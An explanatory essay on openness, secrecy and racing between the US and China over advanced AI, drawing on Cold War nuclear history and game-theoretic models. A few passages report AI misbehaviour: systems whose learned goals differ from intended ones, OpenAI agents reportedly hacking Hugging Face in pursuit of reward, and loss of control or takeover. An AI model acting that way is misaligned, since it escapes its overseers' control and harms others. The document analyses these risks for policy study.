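# Openness, Secrecy and Security Between States That Develop Advanced AI

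## What secrecy, openness, resilience and escalation mean between states

States that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much to tell their rivals, how far to threaten them, and how much to invest in withstanding harm. These choices arise mainly between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Many of those companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Some researchers expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks, to follow soon after. Scholars of international relations developed most of the vocabulary for these choices during the Cold War, with bombers, missiles and Soviet intentions in mind.

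### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. No authority above states can guarantee their safety, so each looks after its own. A government that sees a neighbour building a fleet cannot be sure whether the neighbour means to guard its own trade or cut off someone else's. Both sides can end up poorer, better armed and more frightened, even if neither wants a war.

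The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. He called a world in which attack has the advantage and states cannot tell the difference "doubly dangerous".

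In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A rival that spots a large new data centre therefore learns little about its purpose. It is less clear whether AI favours attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects warnings that it will, for instance by helping people invent new biological weapons, but also includes the view that countermeasures would reduce some of the worst threats.

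### Two readings of the same rival

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, a state arms because it feels threatened. Its rival, sure of its own good intentions, cannot see that it caused the fear and takes the arming as proof of hostility. Threats make the conflict worse. In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has and watches for weakness, and each concession teaches it that pressure works. Writers usually illustrate the spiral with the outbreak of war in 1914 and the failure of deterrence with the appeasement of Hitler.

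The two models imply opposite policies. A government that believes its rival is frightened should show restraint, explain itself and accept some risk to reassure the rival. If it believes the rival is ambitious, it should build up its strength and make credible threats. If it misjudges the rival, reassurance invites an ambitious state to take more, and threats can drive a frightened one to the aggression they were meant to prevent. Jervis did not claim that either model holds in general. The model that applies depends on the rival's aims, which are hard to observe because frightened and ambitious states both buy weapons.

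American controls on the export of advanced chips to China show how hard it is to tell whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a spiral, or "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Someone who holds the deterrence model can accept every fact in this account but argue that China would have sought the leverage anyway, and that the controls at least leave it weaker. Offers of restraint can also be interpreted in different ways. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

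### Kinds of openness, kinds of secrecy

Reassurance usually involves telling the rival something, and much of the disagreement over AI comes from treating "openness" as a single thing. It covers at least four:

- openness about capability, which means letting rivals know how advanced one's AI systems are;
- openness about method, which means letting rivals know how the systems are built;
- openness to inspection, which means letting rivals or a third party check what one is doing against what one has promised;
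- open weights, the published numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone can then run and alter.

China is open with model weights but closed about what else is in training. Its government champions open models, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers on AI governance, write in The Wire China that recent releases by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI set the global standard for them. Anyone can download those weights. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, described to the Los Angeles Times a suspicion that China's talk of practical applications might be cover for an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Only some form of inspection could settle that suspicion, because downloaded weights don't show what else their makers, or the Chinese government, are training.

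Each kind of openness also gives a rival something different. News of a state's capabilities helps a rival judge how worried to be, while knowledge of its methods helps the rival catch up. Publishing a model's weights gives the capability itself to the rival and to every other state and private group, and the publisher cannot take the weights back. Inspection involves the transparency-security trade-off, meaning that information proving compliance with an agreement can also help a rival attack or catch up. Vaynman and Volpe see this as a central obstacle to AI arms control, because monitors would have to intrude on both military and economic secrets.

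Similarly, a state can hide that a project exists, how far it has progressed, or how it works. If rivals don't know the project exists, they can't react to it until it leaks, and then they must guess everything else about it. If they know it exists but not how far it has progressed, they may assume the worst or, just as dangerously, underestimate it. Sarah Kreps, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks this kind of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself because it leads to miscalculation. Hiding only the method is a milder form of secrecy, which leading American companies practise when they advertise what a model can do but withhold its weights and training recipe.

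Even a state that wants to be open about its AI capability may find it difficult, because AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, in a way that planes and missiles do not. Tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same results and disagree about who is ahead.

### Escalation, deterrence and resilience

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. It can be deliberate, but a state can also escalate by crossing a line it did not know its rival had drawn. Between AI powers, escalation might run from trade restrictions to cyberattacks on a rival's project and then to missile strikes on its data centres. Covert attacks add another hazard. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its adversary had already broken into its systems,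 so both sides would expect to win.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the rival after it acts. Nuclear deterrence works mostly this way and depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. This ability removes the reward for striking first. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so the rival sees no point in trying. Punishment requires knowing whom to punish, which is a weakness where AI is concerned. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, observes that a state might never discover who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination.

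Resilience is the ability of a state or society to absorb an attack or accident, keep working and recover. Mueller classes it as a form of denial, along with hardened buildings and concealed AGI facilities, and classes transparency and technology-sharing separately as reassurance. Resilience and concealment both discourage attacks, the first by limiting what an attack can achieve and the second by making its target hard to find. Resilience also limits harm that deterrence cannot prevent. For example, a power grid that recovers quickly reduces the damage from an accident, or from a terrorist whom no threat would have stopped. But a rival may see resilience as threatening. During the Cold War, critics of missile defence and large shelter programmes feared that a state able to survive retaliation would be more willing to strike first.

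### Why AI raises the question now

One fear is that a state will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such a lead could arise if AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which do the research faster still, until a lead of a few months becomes a gap that no rival can close. The leading state might then locate its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile, and so take away the rival's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a second strike.

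James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the Kreps and colleagues volume, does not believe the last step. He argues that the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks, and that the attacker cannot rehearse the operation in the real world. His case is strong where both states have well-prepared nuclear forces. It is less reassuring in a crisis, because leaders act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could be enough to prompt a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the disarming strike were technically unrealistic.

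The other fear is losing control of the systems. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce that behaviour, so a system that does well in training may act quite differently in use. As evidence that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite the reports that OpenAI and the testing organisation METR published in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese officials voice similar worries. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

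A state normally gains when its rival's weapons programme goes wrong, but if a rival's superintelligence escapes control, everyone may suffer. Each state therefore has a reason to want the other to be careful and well informed, even while it wants the other to lag behind. But racing leaves less time for safety research, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it also encourages secrecy and makes the two countries less able to cooperate on such research.

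### Are the United States and China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, contends that the story of a US-China race to AGI is largely an American one. In The Wire China, he and Loke write that most influential policy advisers in China do not think AGI is imminent, that the country's leadership has not made it a national target, and that state plans focus on spreading AI through the economy. They argue that the real race is between American companies, which cite China when they ask for power stations, copyrighted training data and lighter regulation.

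Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, gives more detail, but it is not independent support because one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The March 2026 five-year plan includes only a promise to "explore development paths" towards it, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state-led effort would require. The article also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

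The American government has acted less single-mindedly than its slogans suggest. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, found that the idea had not yet significantly shaped policy. The government has since loosened its chip controls more than once.

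A good deal of evidence from 2026, after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote, counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reported in September that China's state security minister had called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that a foreign ministry spokesman had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". When the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, the Chinese government pressed domestic companies to match it. One of them, Z.AI, has told its staff that it will spend two years on systems that improve themselves, and it names AGI as its goal. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China lags because it is short of computing power, not because of a strategic choice. The historian Niall Ferguson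 (2026) describes a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers, alongside another between companies.

Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, and their government does not want them to slow down. But there is still no public sign of a concentrated state programme to reach superintelligence first and dominate other countries with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds up on that narrower point, though the public record cannot rule out a secret project. The dispute matters because it affects which of Jervis's models applies. American restraint might let a determined competitor catch up if Remler is right, whereas if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American racing could create the competitor that the United States fears. Reassuring facts may not prevent this. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington judge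 their lead by how threatened they feel, so no lead is ever large enough.

People have proposed four responses to these fears. Advocates of openness with shared control want states to disclose their work and put the most dangerous parts under joint oversight, while advocates of secrecy want a responsible state to stay ahead and guard its lead. A third group would deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a scheme known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Advocates of resilience, among them Michael Mazarr with his proposed Resilient Equilibrium, would rather make states hard to hurt. The last two positions don't fit neatly under either openness or secrecy, because a state that threatens sabotage has to see how far its rival has got, and some plans for resilience rely on concealment. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether knowing a rival's progress slows a race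 or speeds it up, whether states can inspect each other without giving away their secrets, whether secrets can be kept, whether sharing spreads the danger, and whether rivals can exchange safety knowledge and warnings while they compete.

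## The case for openness and shared control

The argument that rivals should disclose a dangerous technology and control it together goes back to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Bohr expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb before long whatever its allies did, because its physicists were good and the underlying science was no secret. But the United States and Britain could still choose how Stalin learned of their bomb. Bohr thought that if Stalin discovered a finished weapon that his allies had hidden from him, he would suspect that they meant to use it against him and would race to match it. Telling him early, while the three countries were still fighting Germany together, might lead to an agreement on control.

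### Bohr's open world

Bohr took this argument to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. His meeting with Churchill in May went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, although Soviet spies had already reported much more.

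In 1944, Bohr wanted limited openness about capability. The Allies would reveal that the project existed and invite talks, without explaining how to build a bomb. In his open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, he went much further and called for an "open world" in which people and information would cross borders freely and every country could see what the others were doing. He argued that secrecy had bred the suspicion that drove the arms race, and that only full mutual openness could give states confidence in each other.

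By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and Truman had ordered work on a far more powerful one. The Korean War broke out later that month. In 1944 Bohr had been asking the United States and Britain to give up a secret, but an open world would now have demanded far more of Stalin's police state than of the Western democracies.

### Control by ownership

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a panel of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the panel, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, did much of the thinking. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), the panel concluded that ordinary inspection and policing would not be enough to control the spread of nuclear weapons.

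Inspection was difficult because peaceful and military work overlapped. The same uranium, and much of the same equipment, can serve a power station or a bomb. If every country could lawfully enrich its own uranium, inspectors would find enrichment plants in many places and have to judge what the owners intended. A country could also obey the rules for years while building up a stock of material, then expel the inspectors and turn it into bombs.

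The panel therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as making medical isotopes, under licence.

The panel wanted the authority to own the plants so that cheating would be visible without anyone having to judge intentions. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, inspectors who did none would not have known enough to recognise new threats. The panel also wanted the plants spread among several countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain only a share of the total and everyone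 else would know at once.

The panel did not say how to punish violators. Its plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. It could therefore work only if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated, as Los Alamos points out.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties was worthless, so he added swift and certain punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. He was also less keen on public ownership of mines, and his version allowed managerial control as an alternative. The United States would give up its bombs only when the control system was working. Williams (2005), in a short history for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes Baruch's warning that delegates had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and calls the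 plan revolutionary.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would punish violations on its own territory, and the veto would stay.

Each side proposed the order that suited it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, in return for what Signore Galilei calls a "pinky promise" to disarm later. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was making any. American actions outside the talks did not help the negotiations. The navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and that summer Congress passed a law that stopped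 officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

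### What the failure teaches

People who share Bohr's view conclude that secrecy and late disclosure doomed international control of atomic energy. By June 1946 Stalin had seen his allies build the bomb in secret and use it on two cities, and he had already ordered a crash programme to catch up. Others think he would have refused any version of international control. His government barely let foreigners travel in the country, let alone run its mines. His spies had also told him about the project, so an announcement in 1944 would have taught him little about the weapon.

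Stalin learned from his spies that his allies were hiding a weapon from him. If they had announced it to him themselves, he would have learned something about their intentions. Nobody can show that he would have cared. But his refusal in 1946 is not good evidence that he wanted to dominate rather than to be safe, because a frightened state would also have rejected a plan that required it to open up first and trust its rival to disarm later.

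In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing later technologies, and their findings do not clearly favour either reading. They expect secrecy to play an important and "perhaps harmful" role, which partly supports Bohr. But they also found that support for radical schemes of control can be tenuous and cynical, and they warn that cooperation may itself be risky. If officials on both sides backed international control partly for show, earlier candour would not have been enough to save it. They add that policymaking in such periods may look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy, which is a reason to distrust any account in which one decision settled the outcome. Secrecy probably reduced an already poor chance of international control, but the record does not show that openness would have succeeded.

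*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, blames the failure more generally on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. This fits the Soviet case and probably the American one too, since it is far from certain that the Senate would have accepted foreign control of American plants. Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is an example of this weaker approach.

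Some researchers want to concentrate advanced AI in an international monopoly modelled on the 1946 plans. Rendall and colleagues warn that this would meet some of the obstacles that defeated the originals, citing Zaidi and Dafoe and a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history by Boudreaux and colleagues. AI adds at least two difficulties. In 1946 everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that future technologies may give no such visible proof of harm before governments have to act. Also, a bomb always needs uranium or plutonium, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Illegal AI projects might then be hard to find.

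### The Manhattan Trap

Ashutosh Jogalekar has proposed an AI treaty based on access, an idea close to Bohr's. Any such treaty needs governments that would prefer no race at all to joining one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that governments should have this preference. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence and, without endorsing those beliefs, work out what else they imply.

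The case for racing rests on the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, and a system that can defeat nuclear deterrence. The case also depends on governments understanding all this and acting rationally, since a government that did not grasp the stakes would have no reason to race. Finally, Katzke and Futerman assume that states want survival and security above all, a view known as defensive realism. They think advocates of racing share this view, because those advocates say the United States must move first to protect itself.

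If these beliefs are true, racing invites a preventive attack, because a state that is about to become defenceless has good reason to strike before its rival's project succeeds. There are only a few ways for the leader to escape this danger:

- The rival may not realise what superintelligence means, but then the leader has nobody to race against.
- The leader may hide how far it has got, but its energy use, supply chains and recruitment would probably give it away.
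- The rival may hold back from attacking because it thinks it can win, but then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

Espionage makes the leading state's position worse. If a rival can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, and if the rival cannot, it has more reason to attack.

As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, although players in a game risk nothing. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a state would be much more likely to take such a risk if its rival's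 systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

The next danger is loss of control. A system that can defeat the armed forces of a superpower can also defeat those of the state that built it. The sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive also leaves little time to test whether methods that controlled weaker systems still work. Katzke and Futerman claim that people who believe in a decisive advantage should also expect a greater danger from losing control of the system, but they do not say how likely loss of control is.

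A state that avoided war and kept control of its AI system would still face a threat at home. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A hurried, secret project would also escape the public oversight that liberal democracy depends on, even though American advocates of racing want to save liberal democracy from Chinese dominance.

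Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions, because these dangers fall on the winner as well as the loser. The argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total military dominance. It is much weaker against someone who wants the United States to lead because they expect AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage in trade, intelligence and conventional war. A rival would have less reason to start a war over that kind of lead, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can pursue it without racing to superintelligence.

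### The trust dilemma

Two governments may both see these dangers and still race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone. It would change its mind if it became confident enough that China would hold back.

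Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. The table shows what one state gains from each combination of choices, using the numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. The rival's gains are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
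| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 against 2), and slightly better by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, in the sense that neither side gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did.

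On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that verification "could be far from perfect" and still be good enough. They expect other states to notice the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need. They also think such a project would stand out from civilian AI, so inspectors would need to see fewer secrets. But the tenfold gap between the best outcome and mutual racing is only an illustration, and the required trust rises quickly if the gap is smaller.

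*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B* from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control.

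A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline improves its chance of winning by (0.5 − *x*), so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. If, for example, *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the expected gain from accelerating alone is 2, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when *c* rises above 2.

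| One country's choice, and its rival's | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated, baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline, accelerated | 3 | 1 |

With a shared loss of 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. With a shared loss of 3, it does better at the baseline pace if its rival also stays there, but it needs to be more than two-thirds sure of that before restraint is the better choice. *The Manhattan Trap* also describes a trust dilemma, but its version requires far less trust. A treaty's prospects therefore depend both on which game the two countries are playing and on how much worse a race is than restraint, which nobody has measured.

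The two papers also define cooperation differently. For Katzke and Futerman, it means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model, one of the countries is certain to build AGI, and cooperation only means building it more carefully. Governments might accept the RAND bargain more readily, since they would not have to give up AGI. But compliance would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to tell careful work from hasty work. Under a ban on superintelligence projects, the existence of such a project would be evidence of cheating, an advantage that Lilienthal's panel also saw in its own plan.

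Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks in the same way. If they don't, restraint can fail even when one side is badly frightened. For example, if American leaders put the shared cost at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 3, the United States would accelerate whatever China did, and China, expecting this, would accelerate too. The two governments therefore need common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each takes it seriously and knows that the other does.

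A second version of the RAND model runs over many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more in the meantime than a sudden dash would, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, so that both countries can expect those earnings for longer. Where the prize outweighs the shared danger, cooperation becomes harder as AGI seems closer. This formalizes Bohr's reason for approaching Stalin early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND researcher, also found that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

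### The price of racing

Whether a race is a trust dilemma depends on how much a state loses by racing and gains by winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing get both wrong. They start with the prisoner's dilemma they think these advocates have in mind, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then revise these payoffs in stages.

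They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because it makes catastrophes more likely, from preventive war to a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to address the others. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may soon need them as research assistants. That is a reason to want better systems at some point, but it does not show that researchers benefit from having less time with each one.

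The value of racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap between states may matter more than who first crosses some threshold, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that crossing it gives a state power over everyone just behind. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Theft and sabotage would help rivals keep the gap small. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could widen it, but would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

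At this stage, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, so a state has no clear reason to race against a rival that holds back. The last revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what states could gain by cooperating on safety and reducing the risk of war. This turns the game into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact figures. The last revision is the least secure, since they do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. Their case against racing is therefore stronger than their case that the two countries can reach an agreement.

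Rendall and colleagues (autumn 2026) argue that a state racing to build advanced AI faces a "triple risk" of being overtaken, provoking a war, or losing control of what it builds. The risk of being overtaken is easy to forget in Washington, where people often talk as if the only question were whether to compete. Rendall and colleagues also note that an AI race would increase the danger of war over Taiwan, already a flashpoint, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

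Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a lead and then "cash in" part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not attack first and the US government chooses to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that a single careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

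Rendall and his co-authors are less confident about treaties than Katzke and Futerman, because they doubt that states will necessarily accept the monitoring a treaty would need. They put more hope in research on AI safety, which countries could do together or even alone. Because a rival's accident could harm everyone, a country that learned how to control a superintelligence would have reason to publish the method, much as the United States shared information about devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Such sharing is a small part of Bohr's open world, and it does not require either side to trust the other's promises, but it would not end the race.

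### A rival that wants to dominate

Most of the case for shared control assumes a rival that wants security more than dominance. A government that wanted to rule the world might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and its opponent, expecting it to race, would have to race too. Aschenbrenner thinks that "breakout" from any treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Signore Galilei concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that agreements with dictatorships are hard to reach, even when able people negotiate in good faith.

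Chinese leaders could make the same objection about the United States. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance". A Chinese official who read these statements could reasonably doubt that the Americans only want to be safe.

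The best reply is that an ambitious ruler also has reason to fear losing control. A philosophy teacher makes this argument in the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Let *W* be the value of winning with a system that obeys its makers, *D* the harm if it escapes their control, and *q* the chance that it does. If neither side builds superintelligence, the payoff is zero. Building it while the rival holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), that payoff is negative and restraint is the better choice.

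Someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should hold back if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. Amodei and Elon Musk have both estimated that chance at 10% or more. A ruler who valued world domination as highly as he feared human extinction would need the chance to be above 50%. Hunter Ash, a sceptic quoted in the post, claims that restraint makes sense only when the danger is "well north of 50%". On this model, he would be right about that ruler but wrong about anyone who fears extinction more than they want to win. Ambition raises the threshold for restraint, but only an extraordinary desire for power raises it very far. The domestic threat described in *The Manhattan Trap* should also worry an ambitious dictator, since the people who ran the system could use it to depose him.

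This reply depends on what leaders believe. An ambitious leader whose engineers assure him they have solved the control problem will put *q* close to zero and want to race. The blog post also assumes that each side has an equal chance of winning, but notes that a side that expects to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause if it thinks the danger is low. The United States, which is ahead, is more likely to be in that position than China.

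Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race against a rival that will race whatever happens. They do not think such a rival exists. In their view, racing persuades other states that they must race too, and holding back makes them less likely to do so. This is plausible for a rival motivated by fear, but much less convincing for one that would see restraint as an opportunity.

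Verification does not fully close that gap. If both states want security, each needs only to see that the other is holding back. If one wants to dominate, inspectors may catch it cheating, but its rival then needs a way to stop or punish it. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification leaves the payoffs unchanged, but they expect little need for enforcement because they assume that states seek security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and admit that there are few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Baruch faced this problem in 1946, when he called for punishment that no great power could veto, a demand that became one of the main Soviet objections to his plan.

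## The case for secrecy and a guarded lead

A state that doubts it could enforce a treaty on an ambitious rival can instead try to build advanced AI first and stop the rival from copying the work or buying the equipment. Supporters of this approach have a precedent from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues wanted to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not use it. Bohr opposed them, insisting that secrecy "must never be introduced into physics".

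Szilard got his way in at least one important case. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. He thought secrecy was absurd but withheld the result. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite, got the wrong answer and had no published figure to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner tells this story in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and believes this mistake doomed the German bomb. That is probably too strong, because the Germans also had far less money and political support than the Americans, but withholding the result did leave a capable rival with a serious mistake.

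### Aschenbrenner's plan

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories, stay ahead of China, use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. He thought AGI could arrive by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A later date would make the plan less urgent but leave most of its reasoning unchanged.

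The plan assumes that superintelligence would bring military dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, Iraq lost over 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a state two years ahead in AI would be more than 20 years ahead in weapons.

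Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is a poor guide to whether such a lead would be enough to defeat China. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to also overcome nuclear deterrence, but Fearon disputes this. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also casts doubt on whether AI would give any state a decisive advantage.

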